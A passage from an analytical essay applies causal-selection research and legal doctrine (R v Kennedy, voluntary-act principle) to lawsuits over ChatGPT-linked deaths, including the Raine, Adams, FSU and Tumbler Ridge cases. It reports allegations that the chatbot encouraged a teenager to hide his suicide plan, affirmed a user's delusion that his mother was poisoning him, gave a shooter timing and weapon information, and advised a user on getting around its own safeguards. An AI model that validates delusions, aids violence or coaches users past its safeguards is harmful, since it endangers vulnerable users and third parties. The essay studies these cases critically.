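OpenAI's arguments that the user evaded warnings and broke the terms of use might influence a jury in this way, even though they do not change what ChatGPT wrote. But in the experiment by Gill and colleagues, Brook's rule-breaking lowered Sam's rating by 0.88 points when Sam had behaved well and by only 0.43 when Sam had behaved badly. People apparently do not divide a fixed amount of causation between the parties, and pointing to the user's misconduct should help a developer least when the chatbot's reply was a serious breach.

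### Necessity and sufficiency

Icard and colleagues propose that people judge how strongly C caused E by imagining other ways things could have gone. When they imagine C absent, they check whether E would have failed to occur, with the other circumstances as they were. This is C's necessity. When they imagine C present, they check whether E would still occur if the other circumstances varied. This is C's sufficiency. The strength of C is then:

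P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency

Here P is how readily people imagine something, which the researchers assume increases with its normality, whether statistical or moral.

Suppose a harm requires both an encouraging reply from a chatbot and a user's disclosure of distress, and the reply has a normality of 0.1 and the disclosure 0.9. Removing either would have prevented the harm, so each has a necessity of 1. The reply is sufficient only when the user discloses distress, so its sufficiency is 0.9. By the same reasoning, the disclosure's sufficiency is 0.1.

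Reply: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

Disclosure: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

People should therefore single out the reply, although the harm depended on both.

Now suppose that either the encouragement or dwelling on the distress by writing about it would have led to the harm on its own. Each then has a sufficiency of 1, and neither is necessary, because the other was present.

Reply: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

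Disclosure: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Now the normal factor looks like the cause. Icard and colleagues tested this prediction on 426 people, using the motion detector and three other stories. When the outcome needed both Suzy and Billy, Billy's average rating as a cause rose from 3.37 to 5.61 if he broke a rule. When either was enough, it fell from 4.18 to 3.25. A second experiment, with four new stories in which a cause was rare instead of forbidden, showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

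The chatbot and the acquaintance both urged the user towards a harmful act, and either one's urging would have been enough. If people consider such urging more abnormal from a chatbot, the acquaintance is the stronger cause on this measure. That may well describe how people talk, but it would be a poor way to decide who should answer for the harm, because the worse of the two breaches would count for less.

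### Correlation across imagined cases

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, propose a different calculation, in which people imagine many variants of what happened and select the factor that correlates most strongly with the outcome across them. The variants stay fairly close to the actual events because, for each factor, people keep the actual value with probability s, called the stability, and otherwise draw a value according to how likely each value was beforehand. An event that occurred and had a prior probability of p is therefore present in a share s + (1 − s)p of the variants.

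If c is the share for one factor and a the share for the other, and the harm needs both, the correlation between the first factor and the harm is:

√[a(1 − c) ÷ (1 − ac)]

With a stability of 0, the reply scores √(0.9 × 0.9 ÷ 0.91) = 0.94 and the disclosure scores √(0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.91) = 0.10. The table also shows the results for a stability of 0.73, the value that best fitted Quillien and Lucas's experiments.

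| Harm needs | Factor | Necessity and sufficiency | Correlation, s = 0 | Correlation, s = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Reply | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Both | Disclosure | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Either | Reply | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Either | Disclosure | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

Both models predict the same choice of cause in each case. To separate them, Quillien and Lucas used a game in which a player draws one ball from each of four urns and wins with at least three coloured balls. In two of the urns, one ball in ten is coloured, and in the other two, nine in ten are. The player draws four coloured balls, one more than needed, so no single draw was necessary. The necessity–sufficiency measure therefore gives the likely draws higher scores. The 37 participants instead rated the unlikely draws higher, at 6.45 out of 9 on average against 5.35 for the likely ones, as the correlation model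 predicts.

Many chatbot harms may resemble this game more than the two-factor example. If four risk factors were present and any three would have been enough to cause the harm, people can still single out a rare one as "the" cause, even though the harm would have happened without it.

The evidence does not settle which model is better. In another of the urn games, the player needed two coloured balls from three urns and drew three, and participants gave the most credit to the draw with the middle probability. The correlation model predicts this, but Woodward thinks people may simply pick the most probable winning pair and then the less probable ball in that pair. Woodward also describes a case where the necessity–sufficiency measure failed. An outcome required two moving balls to get past barriers, and both were blocked. The measure implied that people would select the ball that was usually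 blocked, but they had no preference. The structure is the same when a rescue requires both a referral from the chatbot and a response from a relative, and neither happens. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tested the leading models on a more realistic situation, with uncertain effects and both near and remote causes, and found that a new model did as well as they did.

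### Which norms apply to a chatbot

The figure of 0.1 for the reply was an assumption, and choosing a different norm could change it. In *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) write that the norms affecting people's judgments include moral standards, laws, institutional policies, what usually happens and how machines are supposed to work. Most of these apply to a chatbot at once, and they can conflict.

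The next table applies the necessity–sufficiency measure to invented cases in which harm requires both a message and the validating reply it prompted. A message or reply that conforms to the norm gets a normality of 0.9, and one that violates it gets 0.1.

| Norm | Reply | User's message | Strength of reply | Strength of message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual behaviour of a chatbot that mostly steers people in crisis towards help | Violates | Conforms | 0.99 | 0.19 |
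| Usual behaviour of a chatbot that mostly validates | Conforms | Conforms | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Developer's specification that requires refusal | Violates | Conforms | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Developer's specification that puts making users feel heard first | Conforms | Conforms | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Terms of use that prohibit talk of self-harm | Conforms | Violates | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Professional standards for counsellors | Violates | Conforms | 0.99 | 0.19 |
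| Terms of use and professional standards together | Violates | Violates | 0.91 | 0.91 |

People probably would not see a chatbot as less of a cause of harm just because it often gave harmful replies. Their causal judgements seem to depend on what is allowed as well as on what is usual. Icard and colleagues cite a version of the pen story in which professors always took pens, against the rules, while assistants never did, although they were allowed to. Participants still tended to name the professor as the cause.

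The specification is a questionable standard because the developer writes it. The Raines say that OpenAI replaced its old refusal rule with a different instruction. Replies that broke the old rule might have conformed to the new instruction, so a company could make its product seem less of a cause by lowering its own standards. Treating the rule change itself as a possible cause, and judging it by a norm the company did not write, would address this problem.

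The company that runs the chatbot also writes its terms of use, which are an even worse guide to what a person in crisis ought to do. Anyone who cares about the person would want them to tell somebody about their distress. Bypassing a warning is easier to criticize than disclosing distress, so a fair analysis would treat the two acts as separate variables.

The replies in the Raines' complaint violate ordinary moral norms, as would a friend who urged a teenager to hide a suicide plan. They would not be normal even if, as a developer could object, professional standards do not apply to a chatbot because it has no licence and never claimed to be a counsellor.

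Nobody has worked out how people combine these norms into a single judgment of normality. Icard and colleagues cite a study in which people with opposing moral views on abortion and euthanasia made correspondingly opposed causal judgments about those who carried them out. Jurors who disagree about what a chatbot should do for a person in crisis may also disagree about what caused the harm, even if they accept the same transcript and equations.

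### Sound reasoning, blame or a different question

Mark Alicke and colleagues regard the effect of moral norms as a bias. In their view, people want to blame whoever behaved badly, and exaggerate that person's causal role to justify the blame. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann suspect that when participants are asked whether the professor caused the problem, they take the researcher to mean "Who is accountable for it?"

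Neither explanation easily accounts for the reversal or for judgments about machine parts. If participants wanted to blame the rule-breaker, or took the question to be about accountability, they should have rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause whether the outcome needed both people or only one. In a second experiment with 3,000 people, Gill and colleagues found that participants rated a wire as more of a cause of a buzzing sound if it was not supposed to touch the battery. They are unlikely to have wanted to blame the wire or hold it to account.

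*Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*, by O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, provides a third piece of evidence. Mike knocks against a bottle in a bar, Jack reaches to catch it, and Peter pushes Jack away, so the bottle falls. When the catch would have been easy, participants rated Peter's push as a cause at 0.60 and Mike's knock at 0.69, on a scale from 0 to 1. When it would have been difficult, they rated the push at 0.53 and the knock at 0.80. Jack never touched the bottle, so it is hard to see why his chances of catching it would matter unless people were imagining the catch. A second experiment with five other stories found a similar shift on average, but the results varied widely between stories.

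The allegation that ChatGPT urged Adam to hide a sign of his plan has this structure, with his family in Jack's position and ChatGPT in Peter's. The more likely his family was to notice the sign and intervene, the more the advice should seem like a cause. This reasoning is sound, because the advice could make a difference in this way only if someone would otherwise have intervened.

Blame may still have an added effect on causal judgments. In experiments by Gill and colleagues, breaking a moral rule raised ratings by more than two points, while a faulty machine part or organ raised them by 1 to 1.5 points, though the stories were too different for a clean comparison. Icard and colleagues found a smaller effect of rule-breaking in their one story with a good outcome, perhaps because people dislike giving credit to someone who behaved badly. Related studies also give Samland and Waldmann some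 support, since moral norms affected causal judgments when participants read a story but not when they received the information as numbers. Most plausibly, people select causes by imagining alternatives, and blame and the wording of the question can then push the answer further. Anyone who asks a jury whether a chatbot caused a death should therefore ask separately who is to blame.

### What the listener can change

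If Hitchcock and Knobe's suggestion about intervention is right, singling out one cause is useful, even though biases may also affect the choice. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) develop the related idea that a good explanation helps the listener act. In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. A neighbour who also has a thatched roof asks why, and needs to know whether thatch causes fires before deciding whether to replace it.

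Often the speaker does not know what the listener wants to do. For such cases, Harding and colleagues imagine a game in which the listener chooses one variable to change without knowing which of many possible situations will arise. The listener scores whenever the change alters the outcome. If the situations come from Quillien and Lucas's sampling method, the scores correspond to their model.

Suppose a harm requires both a bad reply from the chatbot, which has a probability of 0.1, and a disclosure of distress by the user, which has a probability of 0.9. Out of 100 situations, changing the reply alters the outcome in the 90 where the user discloses distress, while changing the disclosure alters it in only the 10 where the chatbot replies badly. But changing the reply prevents a harm in just 9 of those 90 situations. In the other 81, the chatbot would have replied well and the change produces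 a harm. Changing the disclosure also prevents a harm in 9 situations, so the two are equally good targets for someone who only wants to prevent harm. Woodward makes the same point about fires, which can be prevented by removing either the match or the dry leaves.

When the aim is prevention, a chatbot's reply is worth singling out because the developer can change how the chatbot replies to everyone who uses it. The rarity of the reply is a poor reason. Stopping people in distress from confiding in chatbots would be harder, and some of them would miss a referral they might have followed. Woodward notes that the ease of an intervention ought to matter, although the usual accounts are based only on how frequent each cause is.

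The most useful cause to name also depends on who is asking. An engineer can change the reply or the instruction behind it. A parent is helped more by knowing that a teenager was writing to a chatbot hundreds of times a day, and a doctor by knowing that a new medication seemed to make things worse. Harding and colleagues assume a speaker who knows the facts and wants only to help the listener. Opposing lawyers do not fit that description, so a court should establish which factors were causes before hearing either side argue which one matters most.

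## When a person's choice comes between the reply and the harm

For Hart and Honoré, a deliberate act stands out among the causes of a harm and also stops us from tracing the harm any further back. If a customer buys a kitchen knife and later stabs a neighbour with it, the stabbing depended on the sale, but few people would say that the shopkeeper caused the death. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarize the rule as saying that when a voluntary act or a coincidence intervenes, we do not treat what follows as a consequence of the earlier event, even if it would not have happened without that event. A voluntary act here means one that is free, deliberate and informed.

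English criminal law has a version of this rule. As the study site PastPaperHero explains, the House of Lords held in *R v Kennedy* (2007) that an adult's informed choice to inject heroin broke the causal link to the man who had prepared it. Most serious harms people attribute to chatbots also happen through someone's act, so if the rule had no exceptions, a chatbot could almost never cause a death.

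### Why the reply is still a cause

A structural causal model treats a choice like any other variable. Let R be 1 if the chatbot urges a harmful act, D be 1 if the user decides to do it, and H be 1 if harm follows:

R = 1

D = R

H = D

If we set R to 0, the user does not decide on the act and no harm follows, so the reply is a but-for cause. It is also a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the NESS test and Counterfactual NESS.

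Beckers's nondeterministic equations can leave the user's decision open, which addresses the possible objection that the equation D = R gives the user no choice. If the user might or might not act after the harmful reply, but would not act after a refusal, the harm still depends on the reply.

We also often say that words caused a free decision. A patient who quits smoking after a doctor's warning has decided freely, and the warning was a cause of that decision. A developer that cites its chatbot's referrals to crisis lines relies on the same idea, since a referral helps only if it influences what the user decides.

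The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several uses of the word "cause", which suggests a way to reconcile the formal definitions with the voluntary-act principle. The definitions suit the use of "cause" to explain why something happened, and the principle suits its use to fix how far people are responsible for what follows from their actions. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, argues that experiments on causal selection support Hart and Honoré's emphasis on both choice and abnormality. This still does not explain why a choice should limit responsibility for what came before it.

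### How easily the harm could have failed to happen

One answer is that a choice usually makes the link between the earlier event and the harm fragile. In *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020) call a link robust if the effect would still follow in many other circumstances, which is close to what Icard and colleagues mean by sufficiency. In their example of a fragile link, a lit match ignites a cask of rum on a ship, the ship burns, the insurer loses a fortune, and a ruined insurance executive takes his own life. His death depended on the match, but a change to almost any circumstance along the way would have prevented it.

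Woodward wrote about this kind of robustness in 2006, and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo used it in 2010 to explain ordinary causal judgments. On her account, people accept that X caused Y to the extent that Y depended on X and would still have depended on it in other relevant circumstances.

Dana and Eli are two more invented users. A chatbot urges each of them to do something harmful, and each does it, though neither would have without the reply. Neither got a friend's phone call, a night's sleep or a sceptical second opinion before acting. Any one of these would have stopped Dana, but Eli is deluded, and only all three together would have stopped him. Given the reply, Dana does the harm in one of the eight possible combinations of these events occurring or not, and Eli does it in seven. The reply is a but-for cause in both cases, but its link to the harm is much more robust in Eli's.

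Grinfeld and colleagues tested whether robustness affects judgments. In one experiment, 102 people watched a player throw a dart that determined whether a computer rolled one, two or three dice. The player won if the dice totaled six or more. Participants gave the player more credit for a win when the throw had earned more dice, whether the question was about causing the win or being responsible for it. Hitting a better ring made no difference if it earned no extra dice. But extra dice also make a win more likely, so the next experiment compared footballers with equal scoring rates. Participants gave more credit for a free kick that curved around the defenders than for one that went in because the defenders happened to move. The difference was clear in two groups of participants and uncertain in a third, which had only 20 people.

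In their last experiment, robustness raised judgments of responsibility but not of causal strength. We would expect this if the replies to Dana and Eli were causes to the same degree and the fragility of the link affected only responsibility. However, these experiments were mainly about credit for success, and nobody has shown that the result also holds for responsibility for a death.

We also can't judge whether a choice was free from how robust the causal link is. A reliable hired killer makes the link from payment to death very robust, yet acts freely and knows what the job is. A person in acute crisis may be barely capable of choosing, yet the link to the harm may be fragile, because a knock on the door might be enough to prevent it. Sometimes the robust link starts with the user. William James contrasted Romeo, who finds a way round any wall between him and Juliet, with iron filings,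 which a barrier keeps from the magnet. Someone determined to do harm is like Romeo, and will look elsewhere if a chatbot refuses to help.

### Experiments on manipulated people

If a person's choice makes earlier events less responsible for a harm, that effect should be weaker when someone has manipulated the person. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality* (2015), gave 78 people a story about hungry industrial workers who raid a village, steal food and kill people. The government had destroyed food supplies, in one version to provoke the raid and in the other by accident. The workers were equally hungry in both versions and knew of no plan, but agreement that they deserved blame averaged 4.35 when the government had planned the raid and 5.32 when it had not.

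It also mattered whether the act matched the plan. In a second study, with 334 people, the government always planned a raid on one particular village. Participants gave the workers an average blame rating of 3.89 if they attacked that village and 4.27 if they attacked another, while the government's blame hardly changed. In a later study with four stories and 300 people, participants rated their agreement that the manipulator *made* the others act at 5.27 when the manipulator intended the act and 3.51 when the manipulator caused the situation by accident. They did not think the situation itself had put more pressure on anyone when the act was intended. They apparently saw the manipulator's intention as control at a distance.

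Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested the components of manipulation separately in seven experiments, each with 480 people and six stories. In one story, a tourist on a skyscraper drops something into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, which kills a man. Participants rated causation, blame, free will and moral responsibility from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the four ratings.

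It made no significant difference to the businessman's rating whether the tourist was a person or a pigeon, dropped the object deliberately or foresaw that he would jump. Three other ingredients lowered it:

| What the manipulator added | Rating without it | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intending the other person's action | 4.93 | 4.53 |
| Intending the death as well | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Bypassing the other person's reasoning | 5.42 | 3.63 |

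In the last two rows, the manipulated person also intends the death. Bypassing means going around someone's normal thinking and desires, as when the tourist uses a drug that makes the businessman want to kill. Even then, people still saw the manipulated person as a cause of the death to some degree. When the person's reasoning had been bypassed, agreement that they caused the death averaged 4.57, although agreement that they exercised free will averaged only 2.78.

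The versions most relevant to chatbots are those where an animal, object or robot starts the chain. Agreement that this first link caused the death averaged 4.69 when the next link was also non-human, such as a startled dog, and 3.07 when the next link was a person who intended to kill. People do seem to apply something like the voluntary-act principle when the earlier cause has no intentions.

A user still weighs the arguments a chatbot uses to persuade them. The closest match in the table is the person whose surroundings the manipulator changed without bypassing that person's reasoning, and participants held that person largely responsible. Deception also leaves a user's reasoning intact but gives it false premises. Murray and Lombrozo mention the philosopher Chandra Sripada's suggestion that manipulation excuses people partly because it distorts the information they have.

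Flattery is harder to classify. It resembles bypassing because it offers no reason to do anything, but a user can notice and discount it, unlike a hidden drug. Murray and Lombrozo think some everyday nudges may bypass reasoning indirectly. Months of flattery might do so too, though none of their test stories involved anything so gradual.

All the manipulators in the table acted on purpose, whereas the Raines accuse OpenAI of wanting Adam's attention, not his death. Murray and Lombrozo report a study by Adam Feltz in which participants excused a person significantly less when a brain tumour had "manipulated" them than when someone had done so deliberately. If people think of a chatbot as more like a tumour than a deliberate manipulator, they may excuse its users less than they would excuse a con artist's victims. That seems unfair to the users, because they are no more able to resist influence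 that nobody intended.

### Choices that are not free, deliberate or informed

The rule in *Kennedy* covers informed adults of sound mind, and many chatbot users in the lawsuits are not. PastPaperHero contrasts *Kennedy* with *R v Wallace* (2018), in which a victim with catastrophic injuries chose euthanasia. The court asked whether the injuries the defendant had inflicted were still an operating and significant cause of death. A victim's choice can therefore be the last step before the harm without breaking the chain of causation.

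Children's choices become freer gradually as they grow up. A 16-year-old can make many decisions freely, but has had less chance than an adult to learn that terrible months come to an end, and may have no practice in doubting a confident and sympathetic adviser.

An acute crisis can make it harder for a person of any age to see alternatives, and they may do something they would have rejected the day before. The House of Lords took account of a similar impairment in *Corr v IBC Vehicles*, where a workplace injury led to depression and then suicide. But a person in crisis keeps some capacity to choose and may still be able to decide to call a friend.

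A deluded person may plan carefully, so the act can be deliberate without being informed. How much the delusion weakens the choice depends on whether it supplied the reason for the act. If someone who falsely believes that the neighbours are spies steals a car for money, the motive is ordinary. But the delusion would explain an attack on a neighbour that seemed to that person like self-defence.

False information can keep a person's choice from breaking the causal chain, even when that person is in perfect health. If a chatbot wrongly identifies a poisonous mushroom as edible and the user eats it, the user freely chose to eat the mushroom without choosing to be poisoned. People would not ordinarily say that this choice breaks the chain between the reply and the poisoning. True information has the opposite effect, because a user who acts after learning exactly what the act will do makes a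 better-informed choice.

Emotional dependence is the hardest condition to assess, because people depend on spouses and close friends without losing their freedom. Dependence makes a choice less free when it cuts the user off from anyone who might disagree, or when losing the chatbot's approval has become so painful that the user can't weigh its advice. The hours a user spends chatting are only weak evidence of either.

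It also matters how each condition arose. If the user was deluded before the first message, the delusion makes the user's later choice less of a break in the causal link between the chatbot's replies and the harm. If the replies deepened the delusion, they contributed to the harm both by impairing the user's judgment and by influencing what the user then chose to do.

### The case for holding the user responsible

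An adult who asks a question, understands the answer and acts on it has made a choice. Treating the chatbot as the real author of the act is inaccurate and a little insulting to the adult. It would also give developers a reason to treat everyone as incapable and to withhold information and frank conversation from the great majority who use them well.

The experiments give this view some support. Murray and Lombrozo's participants held killers responsible even when somebody else had engineered the killing from start to finish, as long as nobody had bypassed the killer's reasoning. Martin and Cushman (2016) found that having a choice counts against people even when they mean well. Participants punished someone who accidentally caused harm more if that person had chosen to do the right thing than if they had been forced to do it.

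Users who bypass a warning have a weaker excuse than those who never saw one. The warning gives them information, and getting around it takes effort, so what they do next is more likely to be informed and deliberate. OpenAI relies on this reasoning when it says that Adam Raine disguised his intentions.

Users who seek harmful replies also help to cause those replies. Since a chatbot's replies vary, someone who rephrases a request 20 times may get an answer after 19 refusals. The answer may still be an actual cause of the harm. But the user's intention is more robustly linked to the harm, because it produced the answer and might have led to the harm in another way.

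People can even be responsible for their own impairment. We blame drunk drivers, although alcohol impaired their driving, because they chose to drink before they drove. By the same reasoning, an adult who dismisses worried friends and stops seeing a doctor to spend more time with a chatbot may share responsibility for what follows. This argument holds only if the user knew the risk, as drivers know the risk of drinking.

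The significance of bypassing a warning depends on what the warning said. A user who dismisses a crisis line number has learned that help exists, but not that months of conversation with a chatbot might make the crisis worse. Continuing past the warning can also be a symptom of the crisis. The argument from bypassing is therefore strong against a composed adult who wanted a dangerous fact and knew it was dangerous, but much weaker against a desperate teenager.

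A jury can consistently hold a user fully responsible for a harm and still find that a chatbot's reply contributed to it. Phillips and Shaw found that people blamed a manipulated person less because they believed the manipulator had caused the person to act. The study also tested whether people excuse the person because they have moved the blame to the manipulator, and found no evidence of this.

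### The killing of Suzanne Adams

When a user harms somebody else, the user's disregard of a warning or of the terms of use cannot count against the victim, who made no choice. But the user's choice still comes between the chatbot's replies and the harm, so the voluntary-act principle applies.

*OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports the first lawsuit to connect a chatbot with a homicide. Police said that Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. Adams was 83 and, according to her estate, had never used ChatGPT.

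Soelberg had posted hours of videos showing his conversations with ChatGPT. In them, the chatbot told him that he was not mentally ill, affirmed his suspicions of a conspiracy and said that he had been chosen for a divine purpose. Adams's estate alleges that it also agreed that a printer in the house was a surveillance device, that his mother was monitoring him, and that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. The estate says that he was already mentally unstable, and claims that ChatGPT "sharpened" his delusional thinking and "focused it on his own mother", as quoted in The Independent. OpenAI's first statement did not address the merits of the estate's claims.

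Let S be 1 if Soelberg is paranoid, R be 1 if ChatGPT confirms his suspicions, T be 1 if he comes to see his mother as a threat to his life, and K be 1 if he kills her. The estate's account is then roughly:

S = 1

R = S

T = S × R

K = T

If we set R to 0, he does not come to see his mother as a threat and does not kill her. A defendant could reply that T = S, meaning he would have turned on her anyway. The word "focused" matters because if he would otherwise have attacked a delivery driver, the replies were still but-for causes of his mother's death, though not of the fact that he killed someone.

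The step from T to K is also uncertain. Many people with persecutory delusions never attack anyone, and the public chats do not specifically discuss him killing her or himself. The estate says that OpenAI has refused to hand over the full history. Still, if he killed her because he believed she was trying to kill him, he was misinformed about the fact that mattered most, and his choice does little to weaken the causal link between the replies that confirmed that belief and her death.

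Soelberg's own estate has also sued. In *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, the estate's lawyers at Hagens Berman say ChatGPT convinced him to kill his mother and himself. This treats him as both a victim and his mother's killer. He can be both, but "convinced" is a stronger claim than "sharpened", and the chats made public so far do not establish it.

### The Florida State University shooting

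On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales and wounded at least five other people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, is accused of the shooting and pleaded not guilty to murder and attempted murder, CBS News reports in *Lawsuit against OpenAI details ChatGPT's alleged role in FSU shooting*.

Prosecutors say that ChatGPT advised Ikner on where and when he would find the most potential victims (Martin, 2026, *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting*). PBS reports that one of the lawsuits says he asked about the busiest times at the Student Union. The difference between advising and answering matters because a chatbot that volunteers an idea contributes more to a plan than one that supplies a detail when asked.

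Madison Askins, a wounded bystander, alleges in *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) that ChatGPT explained how to operate the attacker's weapons as well, and discussed how many victims would attract national attention. She also alleges that he could not have carried out the attack without it. This last claim is hard to believe, because a student can find out when the student union is busy by walking past it, and the weapons belonged to the attacker's stepmother, according to CyberScoop.

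Her injuries may still have depended on the replies. Let P be 1 if the user has a violent plan, R be 1 if ChatGPT supplies information, A be 1 if he attacks at all, and M be 1 if he attacks at the moment when the plaintiff is there. One plausible set of equations is:

P = 1

R = P

A = P

M = P × R

If we set R to 0, he still attacks, but at another time or place. So the replies did not cause there to be an attack, but they were a but-for cause of Askins's injuries, even though somebody else might have been shot without them. If he would have picked the same hour without asking, then M = P and the information about busy times made no difference.

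| | Adams killing | Florida State shooting |
|---|---|---|
| What the user allegedly brought | Paranoia | A violent plan |
| What the replies allegedly added | Confirmation that his mother was a threat | Information for carrying out the plan |
| How the replies bear on the choice | They supplied a reason for it | They served a choice already made |
| What the choice lacked | A true belief about the victim | Possibly nothing |
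| The main doubt about causation | Whether he would have turned on her anyway | Whether he would have attacked in the same way anyway |

The voluntary-act principle matters much more in the Florida case, if the plan came first. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has opened a criminal investigation, and Askins quotes him as saying that a person in ChatGPT's position would face murder charges. But criminal law has separate rules for people who knowingly help a killer, so that prosecutors can convict them without showing that they caused the killer's decision. The comparison with a human helper therefore doesn't settle whether the replies caused the deaths.

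The plan may not have come first. The plaintiffs allege long conversations about suicide, mass shootings and notoriety, and CyberScoop reports that ChatGPT offered a crisis line on only two of the occasions when Ikner asked about suicide. If those conversations helped to form the plan, P depends on earlier replies and the case looks more like Soelberg's. (The plaintiffs' complaint that nobody alerted the police concerns an omission by OpenAI, which is a separate possible cause.)

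A North Carolina case allegedly combines the two chains. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him. Asking for such a plan is a deliberate act, and it would weigh heavily against a user who knew the truth about her marriage. But if the earlier replies gave her the false beliefs that led her to ask, her request cannot break the chain between those replies and what she did next.

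## What developers did, left undone and could foresee

Many of the plaintiffs' complaints against OpenAI concern things it did not do. But under the but-for test, far too many omissions count as causes, including a neighbour's failure to knock on the door, so we need another criterion to pick out the few worth discussing.

### Which omissions count

The philosopher Helen Beebee avoids the problem by denying that omissions cause anything. On her view, the gardener's failure to water the plants helps explain why they died but did not cause their death. Sarah McGrath counts an omission as a cause only if the missing act would have been normal, either because somebody was supposed to do it or because it usually happens. That includes the gardener but not the Queen. But two people who disagreed about a developer's duties would then also disagree about what caused a death, even if they agreed on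 everything that happened. It seems better to accept that all these omissions are causes, and to ask separately who had a duty to act, who knew enough to act, and who could have acted without undue burden. The neighbour had no idea anything was wrong, whereas OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of Adam Raine's messages.

With a product, the problem mostly goes away, because a missing safeguard is part of something the developer did. Unlike a passer-by, a carmaker that leaves out the brakes has sold a car without them. A developer that leaves out a rule for ending dangerous conversations has released a chatbot without that rule. To find out whether the omission mattered, we compare that chatbot with the same chatbot plus the rule. The rule has to be specific, since "better safeguards" would have prevented almost anything.

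A skipped test is harder to assess because running it would have prevented harm only if it had revealed the fault and the company had then fixed the fault or delayed the launch. The Raines allege that OpenAI cut its safety testing short, but if ChatGPT's replies went wrong only after weeks of conversation with the same user, months of testing with single messages would have missed the problem too. Whether the shortened testing contributed to the harm therefore depends partly on what the planned tests were.

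A developer accused of failing to warn somebody may not have done anything that contributed to the harm. The user may have supplied both the plan and the weapons, and got nothing from the chatbot that mattered. The developer is then in the same position as the neighbour, except for what it knew.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at a school, injured about two dozen others and killed herself, as Bond reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

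O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister about two weeks later. In June 2025 an automated system had detected Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account, and OpenAI banned it after a human review. The company did not tell the police because it had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required for a report. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, means and time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would tell the police about the account it banned in June.

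According to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, OpenAI's employees debated the matter internally at the time, and some urged the company to alert the police. Bond reports that the victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that neither Lehane nor public relations played any role in the decision. In the remarks that Bond quotes, Kwon does not address whether the investigators recommended a call. Altman has apologized to the town for OpenAI's failure to alert the police.

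The government of British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September, asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). The but-for test requires showing that a call would have prevented the shooting, which is much harder than showing that it could have. That depends on what the police would have done. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026) reports that officers had already dealt with Van Rootselaar and removed firearms from the home. This history supports both sides, because officers who knew her might have taken a warning more seriously, but they had already known enough to remove guns and the shooting still happened.

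Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports a further allegation, that the police had returned the gun before the shooting. If they did, the timing of any call to them matters. A warning before they returned the gun might have led them to keep it, but after that they would have had to go and take it back.

Because OpenAI banned the account, the right comparison is between a ban alone and a ban with a call. The ban alone did not keep her off ChatGPT, and because OpenAI missed her second account, it lost track of a user it had already found alarming.

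The reviewers may well have been right that no attack was imminent in June, since the shooting came eight months later. But a rule that requires imminence screens out the warnings that would give the police the most time to act. The argument for a strict rule is that under a loose one, companies would report many people to the police who were never going to hurt anyone, and others would learn not to confide. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, emphasizes openness about what companies do. CIPPIC points out that the law, not each bank, sets the thresholds for reporting suspected money laundering. One case cannot settle where the threshold should be, because reviewers have to apply the same rule to every flagged user, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many others looked as concerning as Van Rootselaar did in June.

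The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) describes a *Mother Jones* report, which does not disclose its sources, on conversations in which ChatGPT may have coached the shooter before the attack. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, the magazine reported that the chatbot advised her on getting around its own safeguards. If the logs confirm this, the complaint is no longer only about a failure to act.

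### Harming or failing to help

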